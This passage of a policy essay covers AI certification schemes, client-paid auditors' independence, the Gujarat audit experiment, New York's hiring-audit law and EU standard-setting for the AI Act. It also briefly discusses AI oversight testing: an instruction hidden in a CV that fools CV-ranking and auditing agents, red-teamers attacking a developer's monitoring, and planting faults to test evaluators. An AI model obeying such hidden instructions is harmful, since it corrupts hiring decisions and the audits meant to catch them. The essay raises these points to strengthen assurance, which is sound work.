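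The participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a framework for accrediting testers. IMDA responded with a voluntary starter kit. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, the kit covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. The pilot continued as a sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors.

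On 18 May 2026 Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the Foundation was to launch by the third quarter. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes it as a way for companies to find competent outsiders to look for weaknesses before release. Even with an accredited tester, the ranking tool's pass or fail would depend on the tests that the tester and the software company chose.

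### The United Kingdom: professionals first

The British government has so far decided against certifying AI itself. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to improve the market for independent checks on AI. It considered three models, none of which would certify an AI product:

- **Certify or register professionals.** The government chose to start here.
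- **Certify assurance processes, such as a bias audit.** This could make checks more consistent, but smaller firms might not be able to afford it, according to ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector*.
- **Accredit assurance firms.** UKAS could do this, but few standards exist for the firms to certify against.

Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* explains that the other two remain possible later. Starting with people is reasonable, because a professional body can at least remove someone who is incompetent or dishonest. But because standards are scarce, even a registered auditor would have no agreed limit to check the ranking tool against.

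The government has since set up an AI Assurance Consortium. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on the profession, and the trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group, according to techUK in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement.

### Testing without a certificate

Governments can also test AI models without certifying them. The US Commerce Department did this through its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The department asked CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under those terms, CAISI does not pass or fail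 models, and developers can decline to take part. The bills in Congress on outside evaluators could change this.

Britain's AI Security Institute works in a similar way. Both bodies can learn things that a private auditor can't, because they can consult intelligence agencies about what an attacker would need. But neither body's role, as described, includes stopping a release.

The table compares the arrangements by how directly the state decides.

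| Arrangement | Who decides | Legal basis | What is attested | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, medical devices | The FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | That the device is safe and effective enough, or equivalent to one on sale | The company can't legally sell it |
| China, public generative AI | The internet regulator, using the provider's own assessment | Interim Measures of 2023 | That the provider has assessed the service and filed | The regulator can order the provider to suspend the service |
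| South Korea, high-impact AI | Certifiers such as TTA | AI Basic Act, Article 30 | Whatever the certifier's scheme covers | The provider can still sell, but loses priority with state buyers |
| Singapore | Testers, whom the AI Verify Foundation plans to accredit | None that compels testing; the programme is voluntary | That the tester is competent | The company can still sell, and the tester can still work |
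| United Kingdom | Professional bodies, under the current plan | None yet; a government roadmap | That a professional is competent | The professional can still work |
| United States, frontier models | CAISI tests but doesn't certify | Voluntary agreements, under the 2025 terms | Nothing; CAISI may publish findings | The developer can still release the model |

### Too few experts

Opponents of state certification argue that governments can't hire enough people who understand frontier AI, because the developers pay far more. Even setting up the institutions is difficult. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged South Korea's preparations in 2025 insufficient, although the country's AI Safety Institute had existed since November 2024. Singapore's pilot suggests that automation won't solve the staffing problem soon, since testers needed human experts at every stage.

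Supporters reply that officials don't have to run every test. The FDA lets accredited outside reviewers examine some devices first but makes the final decision itself. The EU similarly relies on notified bodies that its member states designate. An authority that works this way needs only enough experts to recognise a poor test, and can use its legal powers to demand a better one.

This answers the objection for medical software, where the FDA has decades of cases to compare, but it is less convincing for frontier models. A state that wants to certify the developers of these models needs some staff of its own who can attack a company's monitoring, as METR's staff did at Anthropic.

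### Political direction

A government may use a safety certificate to control what people can say. In its introduction to the 2024 draft of the Chinese standard, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* concludes that the draft mainly targets content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. The final version keeps this emphasis, requiring at least 400 test questions on the group of risks that includes subversion and harm to the "national image", and only 40 on inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

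Not all of the list is political in this sense. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that several of the risks, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, are widely recognised elsewhere. Official tests outside China can also cover political content. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives and how easily attackers could take control of agents built on them.

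Supporters can reply that a state can limit political influence by fixing the criteria in law, publishing its reasons and letting companies appeal to independent courts. Private certifiers also face pressure, from the clients who pay them. The reply is sound for the FDA, whose decisions courts can review, but it is little help to a chatbot provider in China, where a court is unlikely to overrule the regulator on what counts as subversion. The political risk of state certification therefore depends on the state, and a country that copies another's certification law but lacks comparable courts may get a very different result.

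### Separate national markets

If every country certifies AI by its own criteria, a company has to pass a new assessment in each market. A large developer can afford this, but the software company might sell its ranking tool in only two or three countries. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade offers some protection, because it forbids unnecessary obstacles, including in conformity assessment. But 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, points out in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the agreement's drafters had physical goods in mind. AI is partly a service, and unlike those goods, it changes after testing.

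Governments have started to reduce the duplication. Singapore has mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 and published a joint testing report with Japan. In South Korea, a medical or financial company that meets its sector's safety rules won't have to prove the same thing again under the AI Basic Act, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Mutual recognition could work best for measurements. If a laboratory in Singapore measures how often a chatbot leaks personal data, a regulator in Seoul or London could use the figure and apply its own limit. Mutual recognition would work badly for criteria that depend on a government's own judgement. No laboratory abroad could reliably certify that an answer doesn't harm China's national image, because the Chinese authorities decide what harms it.

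## Do certifiers paid by their clients stay independent?

A regulator in Seoul or London can use a Singapore laboratory's figures only if the laboratory reports what it measured. Under most of the private arrangements described so far, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, but ISO/IEC 17000 still counts that assessor as a third party. Whether the fee affects the findings is an empirical question, and the answer matters a great deal to anyone choosing between a private certification market and state certification.

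### How a fee can affect the findings

Suppose the software company asks three certifiers to quote for auditing its ranking tool, and one is known for demanding extra tests. The company's customers want to see a certificate but rarely ask who issued it, so the company has every reason to pick one of the other two. The strict certifier loses the job, and nobody outside hears about it. Even without bribery, auditors who give their clients the benefit of the doubt keep more of them.

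Certifiers face more pressure when they could also sell the client other services. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research finding that financial auditors tended to produce lower-quality audits for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from selling related advice to their clients, but still allows clients to pay them for the audit.

Several things discourage certifiers from favoring the clients who pay them. A certifier that passes everyone may lose its reputation, its accreditation body can suspend it, and injured people can sue it. Rotation rules can also stop an auditor from getting too close to a client. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes very large online platforms pay for yearly audits, but bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform. *Law and the Emerging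 Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) points out that the UK's Online Safety Act barely considers auditors' independence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these counterweights are enough comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hires and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the results to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

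Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. At most plants, this was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system with four changes:

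- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

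The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some of those plants, which allowed a direct comparison. The approximate results for all pollutants were:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

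The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors correctly reported about six in seven of the readings that were over the limit, up from about a third under the old system. For dust and soot from boilers, 73% of the old system's audit readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that weren't paying them, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

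The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, so the reform reduced pollution at the worst plants without bringing many of them into compliance.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but nobody randomised its timing. The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on rotation and the threat of decertification, because the old system had both.

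### What other studies add

The Gujarat evidence covers one kind of audit in one state. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers more places, using nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when the same individual had been there before. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, or consisted only of men. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so this study can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment can. But its finding on payment matches the one from Gujarat, and its finding on repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors as well as firms.

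Even honest auditing would achieve little if certified companies performed no better than others. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some that had adopted ISO 9001 and similar ones that hadn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They were also somewhat more likely to report no injuries, but the study found no evidence that total injury costs fell.

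This offers little support for the claim behind ISO/IEC 42001 that well-run companies make safer systems. It also does little to refute that claim, because ISO 9001 is meant mainly to ensure quality rather than to prevent injuries.

### Breast implants and the limits of liability

Liability should make certifiers careful even when their clients would prefer otherwise, but it can work slowly, as it did in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

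PIP sold its implants with the CE marking, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland acted as its notified body. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been using cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance. It had not inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

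In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case, C-219/15. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of when a patient could claim compensation to national law.

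National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later, but in 2020 it held in another patient's case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, more than ten years after the discovery, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, so none of this proves that the certifier went easy on PIP to keep its fee. The case does show that a certifier competing on price has little reason to do checks the law doesn't require. Before 2017, nobody was sure what the law required. EU legislators responded with the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. This approach relies less on lawsuits and more on the surprise checks that worked in Gujarat.

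### Delve and the accountants

Technology companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on their security controls. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, used AI agents to speed up collecting evidence and writing reports. Delve claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

Two months later, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company had faked compliance and falsely convinced hundreds of customers that they met the standards. One allegation was that different companies had received near-identical reports. Delve replied that its templates were only starting points. Identical wording is weak evidence by itself, because similar companies often have similar controls. The evidence would be much stronger if the reports also shared test results or mistakes.

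The accounting profession's own safeguard is peer review, in which one firm checks another's work. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* argues that a new firm can sell reports for some time before its first review. Lema AI sells products in this market, but its argument rests on the timing rules, which anyone can check. The American Institute of CPAs has said it will act against members if it finds their work fell short of professional standards. It has also given peer reviewers guidance on the risks of high-volume SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

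Reputation gave no early warning of the alleged problem, perhaps because few people had reason to look. A company under pressure to close a sale wants the report quickly, and its customer often only needs to have one on file.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers tools like the software company's, comes closest to a real test of paid audits for AI. Since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on such a tool to screen applicants has had to notify them, hire an independent auditor every year, and publish a summary of the results.

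The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity.

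For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the study calls "null compliance."

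Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, the auditors may have been lenient, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. The last explanation is quite plausible. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not publishing an audit at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most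 of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

The comptroller's review of the 32 audits resembles Gujarat's repeat checks, except that the comptroller was checking a public agency, which had no client to please. A state certifier can evidently miss problems without any conflict of interest. The comparison covers only the published documents, and nobody retested the tools, so the auditors' own accuracy remains unknown.

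### What carries over to AI

AI companies also choose and pay their certifiers, so the certifiers have almost the same incentive to be lenient. The remedy used in Gujarat is harder to apply to AI. There, a second team could take the same reading at the same outlet, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Most AI certificates have no such limit, and without one nobody can say that an auditor falsely reported a pass. Local Law 144 does define a ratio, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the law's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree, which makes a lenient one harder to detect.

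Weekly releases also make repeat checks harder, because a check ten days later would test a different version of the ranking tool unless the company had kept a copy of the old one. Certification schemes could easily require companies to keep these copies.

Accurate reports are also unlikely to change behavior unless bad results have consequences. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had a reason to avoid bad readings. Local Law 144, by contrast, sets no penalty for a bad ratio.

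#### When the auditor is also an AI

Certifiers have begun to use AI agents in their own work, which creates a kind of dependence that has nothing to do with money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | A separate organisation that the client pays | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays |
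| Technology shared with the audited system | Same model, tools and safeguards | Different model version, some shared tools | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, or a fixed check that anyone can repeat |
| Evidence | The agent's own account | Logs that the provider controls | Signed records with an outside witness | Records from a protected environment that proves which code ran |

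The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 if it used the same model as the system it was auditing. ISO/IEC 42006 and Local Law 144 deal only with the first row.

To see why the second row matters, suppose an agent ranks CVs and a certifier's agent checks its work. Each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given fault 1% of the time. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, the chance is:

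0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

If both agents run on the same model and always miss the same faults, their correlation ρ is 1 and the chance that both miss the fault is 10%, so the second agent adds nothing. An instruction hidden in an applicant's CV that fools the first agent will probably fool the second too. Adding more agents of the same kind helps little. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 and a 5% chance that both agents miss the fault, so even buying from different vendors solves only part of the problem.

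Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how different audits might perform. An outside firm using the client's own model reports 8.9% of the faults its client missed, in the worst category. An internal team with a different model and tamper-evident records reports 51.6%. They stress that these figures follow from values they chose, not from measurements. One of those values looks too high: they assume that an auditor paid by its client reports 90% of the faults it catches, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported about a third of the readings over the limit. Some of those auditors had probably never taken measurements, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether shared technology matters so much more than payment.

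Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade notified bodies generously, giving them a 3 for control. A provider under the AI Act normally chooses and pays its notified body, as PIP did, and this arrangement fits their own description of a 2.

### An experiment for AI certifiers

A regulator could settle much of this by repeating the Gujarat experiment with AI products. Hiring tools would suit it, because auditors already sell bias audits of them and can all measure the same quantity, the impact ratio. The regulator would first have to decide which tools the rules cover and set a minimum ratio.

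Half the makers would then choose and pay their auditors as usual. The other half would get a randomly chosen auditor from an approved list, and the auditor would be paid a flat rate from a levy on all the makers. Every maker would keep a copy of the audited version, and a second laboratory would retest it on the same data without knowing the first result. The main outcome would be the share of tools that passed the audit but failed the retest.

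An experiment with about 40 tools in each group would detect the difference four times out of five if, as in Gujarat, the old arrangement produced 29% false passes and the new one 5%. If false passes only halved, it would need about 125 tools in each group. With several hundred tools, the regulator could also test the random assignment of auditors and repeat checks separately, which Gujarat's sample was too small to do. This would be useful because repeat checks alone would be much easier to introduce than a ban on choosing one's own auditor.

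There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, and some of their evaluators take no fee but still depend on the developer for access. Planting known faults is a better test here. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest inserting faults into test agents and having auditors with more or less similar technology look for them. Developers could test human evaluators in the same way. For example, they could ask a trusted outsider to switch off part of the internal monitoring, then see which evaluators notice and report it.

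## Who writes the criteria, and by what right

Even a certifier free from client influence applies criteria that other people wrote. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the public does not elect their experts. They claim authority because anyone with an interest can take part and the resulting standards have broad agreement.

### How standards bodies adopt a standard

In ISO and IEC, each country has one member, typically its national standards body, and each member has one vote. Companies don't vote, but they help decide their country's position in a committee run by the national member, alongside universities, ministries and campaign groups. The member also nominates experts to the international working groups that draft the standards.

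Under Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, a new standard normally goes through five stages:

1. A national body or a committee proposes the project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and in a larger committee at least five must offer experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. Its experts speak for themselves and not for their country, though their employers usually pay for their time.
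3. The full committee comments on the draft until its leaders find a consensus. This means general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any important group. It doesn't mean unanimity.
4. National members have twelve weeks to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count.
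5. If the committee then makes technical changes, the members vote again on a final text.

A standard for tools that rank job applicants could pass over the objections of eight countries. If 22 of 30 participating members voted for the draft and eight against, and ten other national members all voted for it, it would have 73% support among participating members and 20% opposition overall, which is enough to pass. If four of those ten voted against it instead, opposition would be 30% and the draft would fail.

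CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries and work in much the same way, but larger countries' votes count for more. During the public enquiry, each national body publishes the draft and collects comments. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, every member must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. Since 2023, EU law has allowed only national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area to make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The rule applies to votes, so an American company's European staff can still join a national delegation and help draft the standards.

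ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups, complains in its *Complementary responses to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the regulation* (2025) that some industries write standards in closed associations and push them through fast-track procedures in ISO and IEC. It says this often leaves too little time for input from civil society, small firms and even the industry's own competitors.

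### Who can afford to take part

The European Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). An expert who worked on a standard one day a week, 45 weeks a year, would spend 270 days on it. If each day costs €500, the total is €135,000 before travel. A frontier developer could easily afford this. The company that makes the ranking tool would have to weigh the expense carefully, and an applicant whom the tool rejected has no realistic way to take part.

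ISO has members in more than 170 countries, and each member decides which committees it can staff. Many have no delegation in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, although employers and hospitals in their countries may buy products from companies certified against its standards.

The EU subsidises four organisations that represent people who would otherwise be missing. They are called Annex III organisations, after an annex to the EU's Standardisation Regulation. The European Commission described their grants and their roles in JTC 21, the European committee on AI, in a reply to the EU's Ombudswoman in February 2026:

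| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year, for all subjects | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
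| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These grants cover everything from toys to building products. At €500 a day, the trade unions' grant would pay for about 730 days of work a year, or roughly three full-time people for all the European standards that affect workers. SBS shows that a small organisation can still gain influence, since the leader of a working group can do a lot to shape its agenda. But Annex III organisations can't vote on the final text, and the Commission concedes that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

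### The dispute over JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of JTC 21 and found that industry dominated and that the largest technology companies were over-represented. The Commission cites a questionnaire launched on 14 March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. The results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

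Both counts could be honest if they classify consultants differently. A committee of 100 experts might have 40 company employees, 20 self-employed consultants, and 40 people from universities, public authorities and civil society. A researcher who assumes that the consultants work mainly for companies would count 60 people from industry, but a questionnaire would count only 40 if the consultants described themselves as independent. The Observatory wants consultants to name the clients they represent, which would show which count is more accurate.

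Response rates matter too. If 30 of the 60 people in the researcher's industry group and 36 of the other 40 answered the questionnaire, the second group would make up 55% of respondents, even if the consultants counted themselves as industry. The questionnaire also asked about JTC 21's working groups, whose membership may differ from that of the full committee. Neither count measures influence, because an employee who attends every meeting and has colleagues preparing amendments counts the same as a volunteer who attends twice a year.

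Outsiders can't establish whom JTC 21's experts represent because the experts' affiliations aren't public. The committee's online platform requires a personal login and shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudswoman that it had no official statistics on whom the members represent. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without consent.

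The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to play a central part in writing the standards, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the standards' main users. These reasons explain why company staff take part, but they don't justify withholding the names of their employers from the people the standards will affect.

### Two rulings on the status of standards

The Observatory's legal case rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

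The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began with cracked floors in a Dublin youth centre. The builder sued the company that had supplied the stone beneath them, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret a document that a private organisation had written. The court said it could, because a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited forms part of EU law. It also said that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

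In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards formed part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

The Observatory argues that if standards are law, the people who draft them should work as openly as other lawmakers. It wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission would publish the experts' affiliations and ensure a better balance of interests, consultants would declare whom they represent, and the committee's minutes and working documents would be public.

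A standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the Commission replies that the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It adds that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members, and that EU law therefore requires the Commission to refuse.

This is a fair reading of the judgment, which concerned finished standards, but it is a poor reason for secrecy. Parliamentary bills aren't law either, and legislatures publish them so that people can object before they are passed. The court also did not endorse the Commission's wider conclusion. The European Ombudswoman pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the judges took no position on whether the public interest might also require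 the release of minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission has since cited EN 18286, the quality-management standard, so its text now has legal effect. Under the Commission's reasoning, the public has a right to read the finished standard but, oddly, still not to see how the committee arrived at it or who argued for what.

### What the Ombudswoman decided

Corporate Europe Observatory first put its concerns to the European Commission in December 2024. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle for standards organisations, but said that the minutes and the list of participants could not be shared with the public because of copyright and data protection. In May 2025 the Observatory formally requested the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes. The Commission answered in August that it didn't hold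 them.

By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, an office that investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025 with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, containing 13 questions for the Commission. She was particularly troubled that the Commission had told the Observatory it wasn't responsible for the content that the standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*.

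In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the result, while maintaining that the technical content was the standards bodies' business. It listed what it was doing:

- Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation unit. They explain the law to the drafters but can't vote.
- CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society to take part.
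- In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope.

Anjinho welcomed the reply but thought it left the question of openness unresolved. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more from the standards bodies.

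The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, gave their work a meaningful review, and was trying to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

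Two days later the European Ombudsman announced the outcome under the headline "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". The Commission had won on the main charge, though readers could take the headline, which is accurate, to mean it had lost. An ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding. Anjinho also couldn't have ruled against CEN and CENELEC themselves, because they are private and her office investigates only EU bodies.

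#### A change in the law

New legislation could achieve more than the complaint did. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 one. Standards organisations would have to publish a list of the interested parties that help develop each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by the Greek open technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. EUbusiness reports that the proposal would also strengthen duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and provide free online access to standards developed under EU law. If the published list gave employers and consultants' clients as well as names, anyone could count how many members of a committee like JTC 21 work for each employer or client.

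The Parliament and the member states still have to agree, and interest groups are already asking for changes. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small companies.

The proposal also aims to cut the average development time from six years to four, which may be hard to combine with wider participation. Shorter deadlines would favour organisations that can assign several people to a draft at once, and these are seldom the ones the proposal wants to bring in. *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, attributes significant delays in citing standards to the closer supervision that followed *James Elliott*.

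### The checks on a finished standard

The first check is the Commission's review of a standard before citing it. The Commission often hires outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff, who work from a checklist. Among other things, the requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests must be repeatable. The requirements should also concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The first standard the Commission cited for the Act was about how a company manages quality, so the staff evidently apply the checklist with some flexibility.

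Under the review, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content if the text follows the law and the committee followed the procedure. Refusal also does more harm when standards are late and companies face a fixed date for compliance, so officials who think a draft is mediocre may reasonably decide that it is better than nothing.

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it doesn't fully meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Governments have the staff to use this procedure, but a rejected applicant can't use it herself and would have to persuade her government or the Parliament to object for her.

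The Commission's remaining option is to write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it told the Ombudswoman that it had no plans to do so for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It might also issue guidance to fill the gaps. Common specifications would come from a public authority that answers to the Parliament, but not necessarily through a more open process. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) wants clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in how the Commission drafts them, and would keep them for exceptional cases.

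The public enquiry is the only check open to everyone, and it comes early enough to change the text. But CEN and CENELEC's measures to speed up the AI standards weaken this check, because companies may start relying on a draft that skipped the formal vote, before the committee has dealt with the public's comments.

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

All of these checks concern procedure. Some critics would object even to a perfectly balanced and open committee, because they think certain questions don't belong in a standard at all. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the European consumers' federation, calls for EU law to forbid using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

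The argument starts from the wording of the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights but often requires only an "appropriate" level of something. Somebody has to turn that word into a requirement a company can test. For the ranking tool, this means deciding how much unequal treatment of applicants is acceptable and how much employers should have to spend to reduce it. Engineers can measure unequal treatment, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much of it applicants must accept. Because a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity, the committee's answer will in practice bind most companies and shape what an authority can demand. When Anjinho opened her inquiry, she accepted this much of the argument, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

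Lawyers often add a constitutional argument based on *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, but not wide discretion over policy. If choosing an acceptable level of discrimination is a policy decision, a private committee shouldn't make it.

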